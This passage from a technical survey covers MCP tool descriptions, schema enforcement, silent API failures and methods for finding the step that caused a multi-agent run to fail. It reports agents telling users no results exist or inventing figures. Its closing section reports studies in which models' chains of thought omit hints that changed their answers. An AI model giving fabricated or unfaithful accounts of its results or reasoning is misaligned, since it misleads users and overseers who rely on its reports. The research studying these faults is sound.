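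In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 10,831 MCP servers and used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare the tool descriptions with the code behind them. It flagged 3,449 cases in which the description gave a parameter the wrong meaning, 3,093 in which it omitted what the tool returns, and 773 in which it omitted a side effect. The most common problem, with 7,894 cases, was a tool name that other tools also use, which matters mainly when an agent connects to several servers at once. These counts are approximate because a small model classified the cases and the paper describes its totals sometimes as servers and sometimes as tools.

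*Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) audited fewer tools, 856, and found an even higher defect rate. According to Mastouri and colleagues, who cite its main results, 97.1% of the tools had at least one defect in the description, and 56% had no clear statement of purpose. A category that includes nearly every tool is too broad to predict which ones will fail, so studies that call the tools are more useful.

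### Three calls that expose an ignored filter

Li and colleagues begin with a commercial people-search service. A caller can filter by job level and by company size, and the service expects the range from 51 to 200 employees in the unusual form `51,200`. They sent four requests:

| `seniority` | `employees_range` | People found |
|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
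| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | left out | 160,884 |

All four requests returned HTTP status 200, which means success, and no error. In the second request, the service did not recognize `vice_president`, so it found nobody. An agent could easily conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents. The third request is more dangerous because its result looks normal. Its count is the same as the count with no company-size filter, which shows that the server ignored the range. Most of the 160,884 people work at companies outside the requested range.

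No single response would have exposed this. The researchers therefore compare three calls for each parameter: a base call without it, a call with a valid value, and a call with an altered value. They compare the number of results and the identities of the first five. The altered call can then turn out in several ways:

- An error is what the researchers call an honest failure.
- The same results as the valid call mean that the server understood the variant.
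- No results, when the valid call found some, are a silent failure.
- The same results as the base call mean that the server ignored the value, which is also a silent failure.
- Any other result means that the server read the value as something else, a third kind of silent failure.

The alterations imitate mistakes a language model might make, such as using a synonym, a different separator or a plural, or sending a number as text. Live services can also give different responses to identical calls, so the team made each base call twice. One query returned 3,216,043 results the first time and 3,216,042 the second. The team excluded parameters for which even a valid value had no visible effect. They also repeated calls that appeared to be rejected, because one vendor used the same error code for bad requests and for too many requests.

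The team scored 219 altered calls on 71 parameters from 27 vendors. Servers handled 47 of them as intended. Among the rest, all 111 calls that broke a machine-checkable constraint produced an error. Of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose, 44 failed without returning an error.

The perfect score mostly reflects Monid's own checker, which rejects calls that break the schema. The checker raised 110 of the 111 errors, and those calls never reached the vendor. Calls that broke constraints stated only in prose passed the same checker because it had no rule to apply. The comparison is good evidence that a written constraint protects a caller when some component enforces it, but weak evidence about how vendors treat bad values sent to them directly. Enforcement was also uneven. When the team sent an undeclared parameter to five endpoints through the platform, one rejected it and four ignored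 it.

The paper also reports a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹³ that so large a difference would arise by chance. That calculation treats the calls as independent, although several often tested the same parameter and the failures were concentrated at a few vendors. In the paper's table by vendor, three vendors account for 35 of the 64 silent failures. The table adds up to 254 calls, so it apparently dates from before the last exclusions, but it shows the same pattern, with no silent failures among 122 machine-checkable cases and 64 among 82 prose-only ones.

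### What twelve models did with an undocumented vocabulary

The researchers then tested whether agents make these mistakes on their own. They gave twelve models ordinary requests, such as finding human resources staff at US companies, and ran the resulting calls on the live service. Three of the tool's fields had a fixed vocabulary: department, job level and email status. The published schema didn't enforce any of these vocabularies. The job level and email status descriptions listed every accepted word, but the department description gave only one example, "executive".

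The models chose a department value that silently failed in all 88 scored attempts, such as `human_resources` where the service expects `hr`. They failed in only 9 of 178 attempts for the two fields with full lists. When asked for people with a "verified" email address, they sent the service's term, `valid`, in all 23 attempts.

The researchers then moved the vocabulary into the schema as an `enum` and changed nothing else. Failures on the department field fell from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. Failures on the other two fields, which were already rare, fell from 9 of 178 to 1 of 176.

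This experiment does not separate the effect of a formal schema from the effect of extra information, because the new `enum` also gave the models words they had never seen. The success with the other two fields suggests that listing all the values in a sentence would have prevented most of the failures. The zero is also a count of silent failures, not of wrong answers. For example, `engineering` is not among the department names that the researchers found to work, so a model asked for engineers has to choose a neighbouring category such as `it`, which returns people but not necessarily the right ones.

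To measure the harm to users, the team let the models continue until they gave an answer. Out of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. The model tried another value in only 11 of these, and none of the 11 recovered. Models looking for security staff tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the accepted word was `it`. In another run, a model removed the filter, and the search returned more than 42 million people of every profession.

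A separate model then classified the final answers. Most included some caution, but in 41% of the 94 runs the agent gave the user a false negative, and in 28% it did so without any caveat. In 12% it invented a figure. When asked how many people work in engineering at US companies, one model answered that there were none and another answered five to seven million, a number that was not in the tool's response. An engineer reading these logs would see a normal call followed by an empty result, and would need to know the vendor's vocabulary to recognize the fault.

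The fix is not always necessary. One service did not document the values for its language field, and full language names returned nothing. Every model still sent standard codes such as `en` and `fr`, because these codes are common knowledge. An `enum` also adds little when the documentation already lists every value, as with the job-level and email fields.

When a description lists only some of the accepted values, models may choose a listed value that is wrong for the task. A car-search tool had the description "Vehicle condition: used or new", although it also accepted `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. In all 23 attempts to find certified cars, the models sent `used` and received 21 plausible results of the wrong kind. The three-call comparison cannot detect this semantic misuse because the tool executed the call correctly. With an `enum` that included `cpo`, such failures fell from 23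 of 179 to 0 of 176.

The model tests cover three vendors and simple read-only searches. They are weak evidence of how often agents fail across all tools, because the researchers deliberately chose fields with hidden vocabularies.

### The same information as prose and as schema

*Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, March 2026) is a pilot study that varies the form of a specification while keeping its content the same. Sigdel and Baral wrote one set of rules for each tool and generated both a prose description and a JSON Schema from it. One group of runs used the prose, a second used the schema, and a third used the schema along with structured errors that identified the field at fault and what the tool expected there.

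The agent had to diagnose software faults with tools that searched logs, read files and applied corrections. There were eight tasks, and each run allowed 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps. To measure semantic misuse, the researchers listed acceptable sequences of calls for each task and counted any valid call that fitted none of them. After excluding 12 runs that timed out, they had 276:

| Average per run | Prose | Schema | Schema with structured errors |
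|---|---|---|---|
| Interface misuse | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Valid calls that could not run | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Semantic misuse | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Schemas reduced interface misuse by about 31% compared with prose containing the same rules. Semantic misuse more than tripled, but this does not show that schemas made the agent's judgment worse, because only valid calls can count as semantic misuse. The three kinds of failure totaled 6.86 per run with prose and 6.75 with a schema, so the schema most likely turned malformed calls into well-formed but useless ones.

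No run in the pilot completed a task, so it cannot show whether any of this helps an agent finish its work. The only model tested was a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, far smaller than the models companies use for agents. The two schema conditions produced identical results, which may mean that structured errors don't help, or only that this model could not use them. The experiment is worth repeating with stronger models because it includes the control that the `enum` experiment lacked.

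### Rewriting descriptions while keeping the schema

Several teams have measured the effect of rewriting a tool's description without changing the tool. Wang and colleagues made versions of ten servers that behaved identically but had good or poor descriptions. They replaced the tool names with random identifiers so that GPT-4o mini had to choose by the description, and sent 100 requests for each server. A clear statement of what the tool does and when to use it raised the selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accurate descriptions added 8.8 percentage points, and complete ones added 5.9. When several equivalent servers competed, the model chose the one with the improved description 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

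These figures measure whether the model picked a tool, not whether it called the tool correctly. Selection is also easy to manipulate. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a tool's description can drastically increase how often models use it over competing tools. A high selection rate may reflect persuasive wording as much as useful information.

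Task success is a better measure. According to a summary by MCP Playground Online, a website for MCP developers, Hasan and colleagues found that fuller descriptions raised task success by a median of 5.85 percentage points. According to the same summary, expanding descriptions carelessly can make results worse.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, report larger gains. They trained a small model to rewrite tool descriptions. They first gave it summaries of past successful and failed calls, then gradually withdrew them so that the model learned to write descriptions for tools nobody had yet tried. In one example, an agent asks a tool for the publication year of "Law of Universal Gravitation". The original description does not explain that the tool needs the title of the work. When the description includes this, the agent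 sends *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and gets an answer.

The team tested the rewritten descriptions with GPT-4.1 on tools absent from the training data. "Written guidelines" in the table means that a model rewrote each description according to general advice, without the special training:

| Requests completed | Original | Written guidelines | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
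| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5% | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| RestBench, film database | 49.5% | 58.0% | 74.9% |
| RestBench, Spotify | 34.9% | 45.7% | 49.3% |

General guidelines account for most of the improvement on StableToolBench, so a developer can get much of the benefit there by writing descriptions carefully. Training made a bigger difference on the film database. When the agent also had up to 150 irrelevant tools to choose from, the rewritten descriptions raised the completion rate by an average of 60.89% relative to the originals.

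In the tests in the table, the software called the correct tool after each step, whatever the agent had chosen, so one mistake did not affect the next step. Agents in real use do not get this correction, and neither did those in the test with extra tools. Li and colleagues raise another problem with StableToolBench, which replaces live services with stored responses and an AI simulator that follows the documentation. No documentation mentions that a server will silently ignore a value, so gains on this benchmark cannot show that better descriptions prevent silent failures.

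Rewriting also adds many constraints in prose. Fewer than 12% of tools had descriptions that stated any parameter limits before rewriting, compared with 94.2% afterward. Results with the full written lists in the people-search test suggest that models will usually follow such statements, but no checker can enforce them. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that their rewriter may invent limits that the server does not have, and they have not measured how often it does.

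### What a client can learn from an error

When a checker rejects a call, the agent has to decide whether to correct it, wait, log in, use another tool or stop. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) examined how much of that decision ordinary software can make from the error alone. He triggered 21 harmless failures on ten live MCP servers, for example by calling a tool that did not exist or sending text where a number belonged. For each failure, he recorded what a program could determine from fields with a fixed meaning, and what became clear when the error text was read too.

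| What the error result reveals | From fixed fields | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| That the call failed | 18 | 21 |
| The general response needed, such as correcting the request | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| The field, tool or credential at fault | 0 | 18 |
| A complete corrected request | 0 | 0 |
| When it is safe to send the request again | 0 | 0 |

In three cases, the server marked the result as a success and mentioned the failure only in the text, so a monitoring program that counts error flags would miss the failure. In the other cases, the fixed fields were enough to count failures but not to group them by cause.

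The last row matters most for agents that spend money, since a refund request that timed out may already have gone through. Mehan found no standard field for this information in the July 2026 version of MCP, which partly explains why it is missing. He avoided causing timeouts, overloads or half-finished operations on other people's servers, so the sample lacks the failures in which this information would be most useful. He also did all the coding himself.

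Adding a standard code for the cause of an error did not help the two small models he tested. Llama 3.2 chose the preferred response in 42 of 105 decisions without the code and 39 with it. For a version of Qwen 3.5, the count fell from 6 to 5. Both did much better when the error included the recommended action, which mainly shows that they could follow an instruction. Qwen also chose to repeat the failed request unchanged in about a quarter of its decisions.

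Li and colleagues found that all 113 rejections from Monid's checker named the faulty parameter and listed its legal values, while the 14 rejections from vendors read only "Invalid input: HTTP 400". They argue that an agent can use the detailed errors to correct its call but has to guess after the vendors' errors. This is plausible, but the retries they counted followed empty results rather than errors. Sigdel and Baral tested structured errors, but their model was too weak to benefit. These studies therefore don't show whether detailed errors help capable agents finish more tasks.

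### Whether better models remove the need

Models are improving quickly, and a good enough one might manage with informal documentation. Some evidence supports this. The models in the people-search test used standard language codes without help and followed complete written lists nearly every time. On another benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, Guo and colleagues found that rewritten descriptions improved Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2.39 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro Preview by 1.43. Both models already did well and the gains were small, although the rewrites changed descriptions and not schemas.

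The objection fails when the missing information is an arbitrary choice by the vendor, because a model can't work out from general knowledge that one company files security staff under `it`. Eleven of the twelve models, including recent ones such as Grok 4.6, called the people-search tool regularly. With the published schema, each of the eleven failed 8 to 10 times in roughly 24 attempts, regardless of its maker, size or price.

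A better model could experiment, as the researchers did when they recovered the vocabularies by trying many words and keeping those that returned results. With an inexpensive search tool, a more persistent agent might have succeeded this way where these gave up. But each experiment takes time and money, and some tools are unsafe to experiment with, such as a refund tool that an agent would have to test by sending refunds of different sizes to learn which unit it uses.

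A checker also works on every call, however good the model is. Even when given the `enum`, the models sent a value outside it in 3 of 395 calls (less than 1%). A busy agent makes many calls, so even a low error rate matters, and the checker can reject each bad value before it does any harm.

Better models and better schemas cannot fix an unreliable tool. *MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models wrote the correct call with how often the call produced the right result. Qwen3-coder scored 89% for the call and 29% for the result on browser tasks, compared with 91% and 87% on file tasks. Some servers returned a success status (200) with an error message inside, such as a failure to find an address. These scores for 2025 models are out of date, but newer models would still depend on the server to carry out their calls.

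### Longer prompts, outdated schemas and wrong rejections

Every specification the model reads takes up part of its input. Fan and colleagues counted an average of 288 tokens per tool, or about 25,000 for the 87 tools in their benchmark, and payment tools averaged 657 each. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) explains that existing MCP software usually puts full schemas and tool outputs into the model's input, which leaves less room for the task itself. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (2025) examined 399 comments on MCP, in which users complained that tools failed because their descriptions were too long and that prompts ran to about 11,700 tokens, 40% of them MCP instructions.

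Offering fewer tools saves more space than removing constraints. Mastouri and colleagues filtered and grouped tools, which cut the median number per service by a third. Offering fewer parameters can also help. When Li and colleagues showed models all twenty parameters of one tool, two models filled in a value they had no source for on every call, while five others never did. A list of about seventeen department names takes little space by comparison. A list of every city or company would be impractical, and a separate lookup tool would be better.

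Outdated schemas are harder to avoid, because a schema is usually a second copy of rules already in the server's code. If programmers update only the code, the checker keeps enforcing the old rules. Guo and colleagues had to correct some of the schemas in StableToolBench because they did not match what the servers required. An outdated schema also misleads anyone who later checks recorded calls against it. Generating the schema from the code reduces this risk, but only for rules coded in a form the generator can read.

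A strict schema can also reject values that the server would have accepted. If someone had turned "used or new" into an `enum`, the checker would have blocked every correct request for certified pre-owned cars. Limits that a rewriting model invented could cause the same problem, as could the vocabularies that the SilentProbe team recovered by trial and error, which may be missing valid words. A smaller problem is that an exact list rejects harmless variations. Some of the 47 altered values that servers interpreted correctly differed only in details such as capital letters, and an exact list would have rejected those too.

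The effect of a wrong rejection depends on what the agent does next. If the error lists the legal values, an agent looking for certified cars may retry with `used`, which turns a visible error back into semantic misuse. The vendor can detect this if its log also keeps rejected calls, because repeated requests for `cpo` would show that the list is missing a value.

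## Experiments on finding the cause of a failure from its log

Even with a complete log, an engineer has to read a lot to find the mistake that made a run fail. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked for every mistake in 44 failed runs of one agent system and found 295, almost seven per run. Some did no lasting harm because the agents recovered a few steps later.

Since 2025, researchers have tested automated methods of failure attribution by collecting logs of failed runs, asking experts to mark the component and the step at fault, and counting how often a method gives the same answer. The component is usually one agent with a particular job, such as browsing the web or planning, because most of these systems divide the work among several agents. The marked step is called the decisive step, and a method's score depends heavily on how that step is defined.

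### Two definitions of the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive step through an imagined correction. They take a failed run and replace one mistaken action with a correct one. The steps before it stay as they were, and the later steps adjust to the change. If the run would now succeed, the mistake was decisive. If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts:

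```text
Z(run) = 1 if the run fails, 0 if it succeeds

step t qualifies if   Z(run) = 1  and  Z(run with step t corrected) = 0
decisive step     =   the smallest t that qualifies
```

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point of no return instead. They consider every way in which the run could still continue after a given step:

```text
decisive step = the smallest t such that every feasible
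                continuation after step t ends in failure
```

The two definitions can pick different steps when one component has the job of checking another. Suppose the shop with the refund tool adds an agent that compares every refund with the customer's message before it goes out:

| Step | Component | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Passes on the request to refund $50 |
| 2 | Refund agent | Prepares a refund with `amount` 50, which means 50 cents |
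| 3 | Checker | Compares the refund with the request and approves it |
| 4 | Refund agent | Sends the refund |

Zhang and colleagues' definition makes step 2 the decisive step, because a correct amount there would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues' definition makes it step 3, because the checker could still have stopped the refund. A benchmark accepts only one of these answers. An engineer who blames step 2 will repair the tool definition, and one who blames step 3 will rewrite the checker's instructions, but the shop probably needs both repairs.

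Neither definition works well if people apply it literally. When Zhang and colleagues correct a step, they also let every later step become correct, so even a harmless early slip could meet their definition. In practice, their annotators looked for the most serious mistake, a judgment they found subtle and sometimes subjective. Chen and colleagues' definition has the opposite problem. Agents vary from run to run, so an agent will nearly always notice the error in some continuation. Their annotators therefore had to judge which component was responsible for catching it.

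Barke and colleagues use a third wording, the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover. In one real run, this changes which step is labeled as the cause. An agent called WebSurfer failed to open some research papers, and Zhang and colleagues' benchmark labels step 3 as the cause. But the run continued after the coordinating agent gave the job to FileSurfer, an agent that works with files. Barke and colleagues choose step 33, where FileSurfer tried to read a file at an address that did not exist, although it had saved the download somewhere else. A method that finds one of these steps gets no credit on a benchmark that uses the other.

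### The first benchmark and its low scores

Zhang and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures on questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled for each question, with runs of at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a system that Microsoft's developers designed by hand, with runs of up to 130 steps.

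Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled these cases through discussion.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to find the same components and steps in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and answers. In the step-by-step method, it reads one more step at a time and stops at the first mistake it sees. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then which half of that half, until one step is left. These are the scores when the model also had the correct answer to the original question:

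| Method | Component, short runs | Component, long runs | Step, short runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

The all-at-once method, in which a model reads the whole log, was better at naming the component but worse than a random guess at finding the step in short runs. In the longest runs (93 to 130 steps), every method found almost no decisive steps. The all-at-once method still came within five steps of the decisive one in 43.1% of the long runs, which would at least give an engineer a place to start reading.

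When Zhang and colleagues added up the verdicts for Magentic-One, every method correctly identified WebSurfer as the component most often at fault. Verdicts that are too unreliable to explain any one failure may still help a developer decide which agent to improve first.

### What full traces add

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not the full input it read. Chen and colleagues judged that a developer could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures (about 39 of 184) from such logs. They built a benchmark called TraceElephant to measure how much the missing information matters.

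They ran three systems 380 times and kept the 220 runs that failed: 85 from Captain-Agent, which assembles a team for each task, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. For SWE-Agent, the components are functions such as planning and using tools. The team placed a small program between each system and its language model, which copied every request and response without any change to the agents' own code. The resulting traces have three groups of fields:

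- metadata about the whole run, including the task, the agents, their prompts and tools, and the system's design and code;
- the input to each step, including the instructions, earlier messages and any context that the scaffold added;
- the output of each step, along with the name, arguments, result and status of any tool call.

Three annotators with experience of debugging such systems marked the component and the step at fault. Their independent first answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. By a common rule of thumb, firm conclusions require an alpha of at least 0.8 and tentative ones at least 0.667, so the step labels fall just short of even the lower threshold. The annotators then discussed their disagreements and agreed on every label, but experts who repeated the process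 might well choose different steps in some runs. This limits how high an automated method can reasonably score.

Chen and colleagues' main method is itself a small agent. It can list the outputs of all the steps, open the input and output of any one step, and submit an answer. They gave it the correct answer to the original task, used GPT-4o as its model, and removed groups of fields from the same 220 traces. The case counts here are rounded conversions of the published rates:

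| What the method could read | Component found | Step found | Steps found out of 220 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% | 67 |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% | 51 |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% | 42 |
| Neither | 54% | 17% | 37 |

The paper reports a relative improvement of up to 76% from full traces. The share of failures in which the method found the decisive step rose from 17% to 30%, a gain of 13 percentage points, or about 30 more failures out of 220. Even with the full trace, the method missed the decisive step in about 153 cases.

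This comparison is still the best evidence so far that a more complete log helps to find a cause, because only the log changed while the failures, labels and model stayed the same. The all-at-once method showed a similar drop, from 28% to 16%. OpenTelemetry's default settings, which record neither inputs nor outputs, would give an investigator less information than the least complete of these logs.

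The experiment provides less evidence about interface specifications, because it never removed the tool descriptions alone. The metadata lists the agents' tools but also contains their prompts and the system's code, and a step's input may repeat some of the same information. The ablation also used only GPT-4o, now an old model, and newer models may be better at guessing what a missing input contained.

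Early mistakes were the hardest to find. When Chen and colleagues divided the Magentic-One runs into thirds, the methods found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third, 19% in the middle and 52% in the last. A bad plan may cause no visible trouble for many steps, while the evidence of a late error tends to appear close to it.

Providing the correct answer helped too. Without it, the main method's success rate fell from 30.3% to 26.1%, or from about 67 cases to 57. Many real investigations start without a reference answer, though the refund engineer would have one in the customer's request for $50.

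### Testing a suspected step by replay

Testing whether a step in a log caused the failure requires rerunning the system with a change, so Chen and colleagues included a working copy of each system with its traces. Their replay method begins with up to three suspected steps from the method described above. For each one, the model also writes what the step should have produced without the suspected mistake. The software replays the run up to that step, changes the step's input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checks whether the next three steps match the expectation.

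Replay raised the share of decisive steps found from 30.3% to 33.3%, or from about 67 to 73 of the 220 failures. The paper reports this as a 10% improvement, which is again relative. For components, the rate rose from 65.9% to 66.7%, or about two more cases.

Six more cases is a small gain for the work of building and running copies of three agent systems, but the test was also weak. It did not continue each run to the end, so it could not show that a correction would have made the task succeed. Chen and colleagues stopped early because many of the failures came from flaws in a system's design, and even a good correction was often not enough to complete the task. They also found that longer replays added more random variation. The model wrote the expected result itself, so a mistaken theory could pass because the expected result contained the same mistake.

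FAMAS, a method by Ge and colleagues, instead reruns the whole failed task many times and looks for actions whose presence varies with whether the run succeeds. In a comparison on Who&When, it found 29.3% of the decisive steps without using a language model to judge which step was decisive.

Most developers would find either approach hard to copy. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) point out in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that current testing frameworks offer little support for controlling, replaying or even logging the random parts of a run. For tools with real effects, such as the refund tool, developers would also need simulated versions that behave the same way.

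### Checking each step against rules

Barke and colleagues take a different approach with AgentRx, a diagnostic program from Microsoft. It gives a language model a list of specific rule violations to consider along with the log. Tool schemas are among the sources of these rules. The program works in five stages:

1. It converts the log into a common format, so that the same software can read traces from different systems.
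2. A language model writes general rules from the tool schemas and, if there is one, from the organization's policy document. In the refund case, one rule would be that `amount` must be an integer of at least 1.
3. At each step, the model writes further rules from the task and from what has happened so far. After the customer's request, it might add that the refund must equal $50.
4. Each rule has a condition that states when it applies and a test that the step must pass. Ordinary code runs the test where it can, for example to compare two numbers, and a language model judges the rest. The program records each violation with its step number and the evidence for it.
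5. Another call to a language model reads the task, the trace, the violations and a checklist of failure types, then names the first step whose violations explain the failure. It may overrule a violation that looks mistaken in context.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent looks up a product and reports that 11 T-shirt options are available. AgentRx writes a rule that the reported number must match the tool's response, counts the available options and finds a different number. The same approach would catch the fifty-cent refund only if the server's response contained the amount.

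To test AgentRx, the researchers labelled 170 failed runs from four sources. The fairest comparison is between a judge that reads only the trace and the failure types, and the same judge with both the violations and the checklist. Both used GPT-5:

| Source of the runs | Runs | Judge alone | Judge with violations and checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, simulated retail service | 39 | 29.9% | 39.3% |
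| Flash, cloud incidents at Microsoft | 42 | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Magentic-One, web and file tasks | 44 | 32.6% | 35.6% |
| Traces from two earlier benchmarks | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Overall, the judge found the decisive step in about 92 of the 170 runs instead of 83. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 75%, compares AgentRx with a method adapted from Who&When. It also uses the best-performing version of AgentRx for each source, so it somewhat overstates the improvement a developer should expect. The Flash runs have a median length of three steps, so the judge performed well on them without AgentRx.

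The violations sometimes misled the judge. In one Flash run, a database query failed because the server was unreachable, but most of the violations concerned how the agent had written the query. In another run, an agent wrongly believed that it had downloaded a PDF, but AgentRx attributed the failure to a content filter that stopped the run much later, at step 51.

According to the labels, only one of the 170 runs failed because of an invalid tool call. About 52 failed because an agent misread a tool's output, and 41 because it did not follow its instructions or plan. Invalid calls probably cause few lasting failures because they produce an error and the agent can try again. A program that only checked recorded calls against their schemas would have explained almost none of these failures, though schemas may still help by preventing wasted steps. Barke and colleagues did not test AgentRx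 without the schema rules, so their experiment cannot show how much those rules contributed.

### Following an error through the run

An early mistake often spreads as later steps reuse its result, and it may go unnoticed until the final answer. *Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents DeFA, a method that reconstructs how the mistake spread. It first links each step to the later steps that depend on it. Some links follow from how the system works, such as the link between a tool request and its result. A language model infers the rules for these links from the log's format, and ordinary code applies them. The model then finds the remaining links by identifying steps that use something from an earlier step, such as a calculation that contains a retrieved number.

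DeFA then lists steps that may have broken a requirement of the task. It traces each step backward to find where its information came from, and forward to see whether later steps repeated, worsened or corrected the error. A final call to the model compares the listed steps and checks whether a correct action was possible at each one and would have led to success. For long runs, DeFA processes one segment in full alongside summaries of the others.

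Deng and colleagues give the example of a question about how many films appear in two box-office rankings. At step 12, an agent retrieves a table of films. At step 16, another agent compares the rankings but leaves out *Demon Slayer*, which is tenth in the table. At step 19, the system answers five, although the correct count is six. DeFA connects the three steps, checks the table against the comparison, and identifies step 16 as the cause. A method that looked only for a visibly wrong answer would have chosen step 19.

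The links make the verdict easier to check because an engineer can look for the film in the table at step 12. But a language model wrote many of the links, and it can miss a dependency or invent one.

### Scores in late 2026

Scores have risen a good deal since 2025 because both methods and models have improved. Besides DeFA, three recent studies are useful for comparison.

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, a filter that learns what successful runs look like. It selects the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run, adds the steps directly connected to them, and passes only these to a language model. With the filter, GPT-5 found 29.9% of the decisive steps in Who&When, compared with 16.3% without it. Leaving out text helped here but did harm in TraceElephant. The results are compatible because DuoTrace removes steps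 after the failure, when the whole run is available. Developers can get both benefits by storing the full trace and filtering it for reading.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, noticed that the consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself. In one run, a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant page, and the agent spent the following steps trying and failing to recover. Their method, SOAP, runs a small language model over the log and uses the model's internal activity to score how abnormal each step is. It then passes part of each step's score back to the earlier steps that step seems to depend on.

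Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply asked current commercial models for the decisive step. Here are some of the highest scores from these studies:

| Test runs | Method | Model | Decisive step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, all runs | DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 52.7% |
| Who&When, all runs | DuoTrace with CORRECT, another diagnostic method | Qwen3.5-plus | 50.0% |
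| Who&When, short runs | Direct question | GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% |
| Who&When, long runs | Direct question | Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | DeFA | GLM-5.2 | 80.3% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 23.2% |

Who&When Pro uses runs with deliberately inserted errors, which appear to be much easier to find than natural ones, so the 80.3% scored on it does not mean the problem is nearly solved. With the same GLM-5.2 model, the simple all-at-once method scored 69.7% on Who&When Pro and 17.9% on the original Who&When. On failures that arose naturally in runs of more than a few steps, even the better methods miss the decisive step about half the time or more.

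Some of the test sets are very small. Judging from their percentages, Zheng and colleagues used about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Claude Opus 4.8's 39.3% on the long runs is 11 correct answers, one more than Claude Opus 5. Better models clearly do help, since the commercial models scored between 25.0% and 39.3% on the long runs, compared with 10.7% or less for the small open models. The researchers conclude that performance does not rise consistently with a model's size or ability, which is true among the small open models but not between them and the commercial ones.

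Results can differ as much between research teams as between methods. Chen and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, using the all-at-once method without the correct answer, found 23.1% of the decisive steps in the Magentic-One runs of TraceElephant. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues tested the same model with a method of the same name on half of those runs and got 5.8%. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so the prompts or the preparation of the logs probably differed. Chen and colleagues also tried to reproduce four published methods, including FAMAS, and could not match the scores in the original papers.

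### The model's reasoning as evidence

An engineer who looks for the cause of a wrong tool call in the chain of thought just before it may not find it there. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. In the other cases, the chain of thought argued for the answer without mentioning the hint that had changed it.

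If a hint gives away the answer, a model can easily use it without writing anything down. Later that year, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested harder hints, which the models could use only by working through them in text. Their reasoning nearly always showed that they had used these hints. The chain of thought is therefore probably more informative about a long calculation than about a quick choice, such as whether to write 50 or 5000.

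Zheng and colleagues (2026) found a related gap between what a model writes and what it represents internally. They trained a linear probe, a simple statistical classifier, to find the decisive step from a model's internal activity while it read a log. With one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found 47.6% of the decisive steps in short runs, while the best of three prompting methods found 14.3%. The researchers describe this as a model that knows the answer but won't say it. The experiment doesn't fully support that description, because the probe learned from labelled examples that the prompted model never saw and may have picked up patterns that the model itself does not use. The study also compared the probe with the model's answers, not with its chain of thought. The results do support the narrower claim that a model's text can omit information present inside the model.

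The chain of thought is therefore useful for finding possible causes of a failure, but not reliable enough to confirm them. If the refund agent wrote "the amount is in dollars" before it sent 50, the engineer has a specific theory and can test it by adding the unit to the tool definition and replaying the run several times. If the agent wrote nothing about units, the missing unit may still have contributed to the failure.

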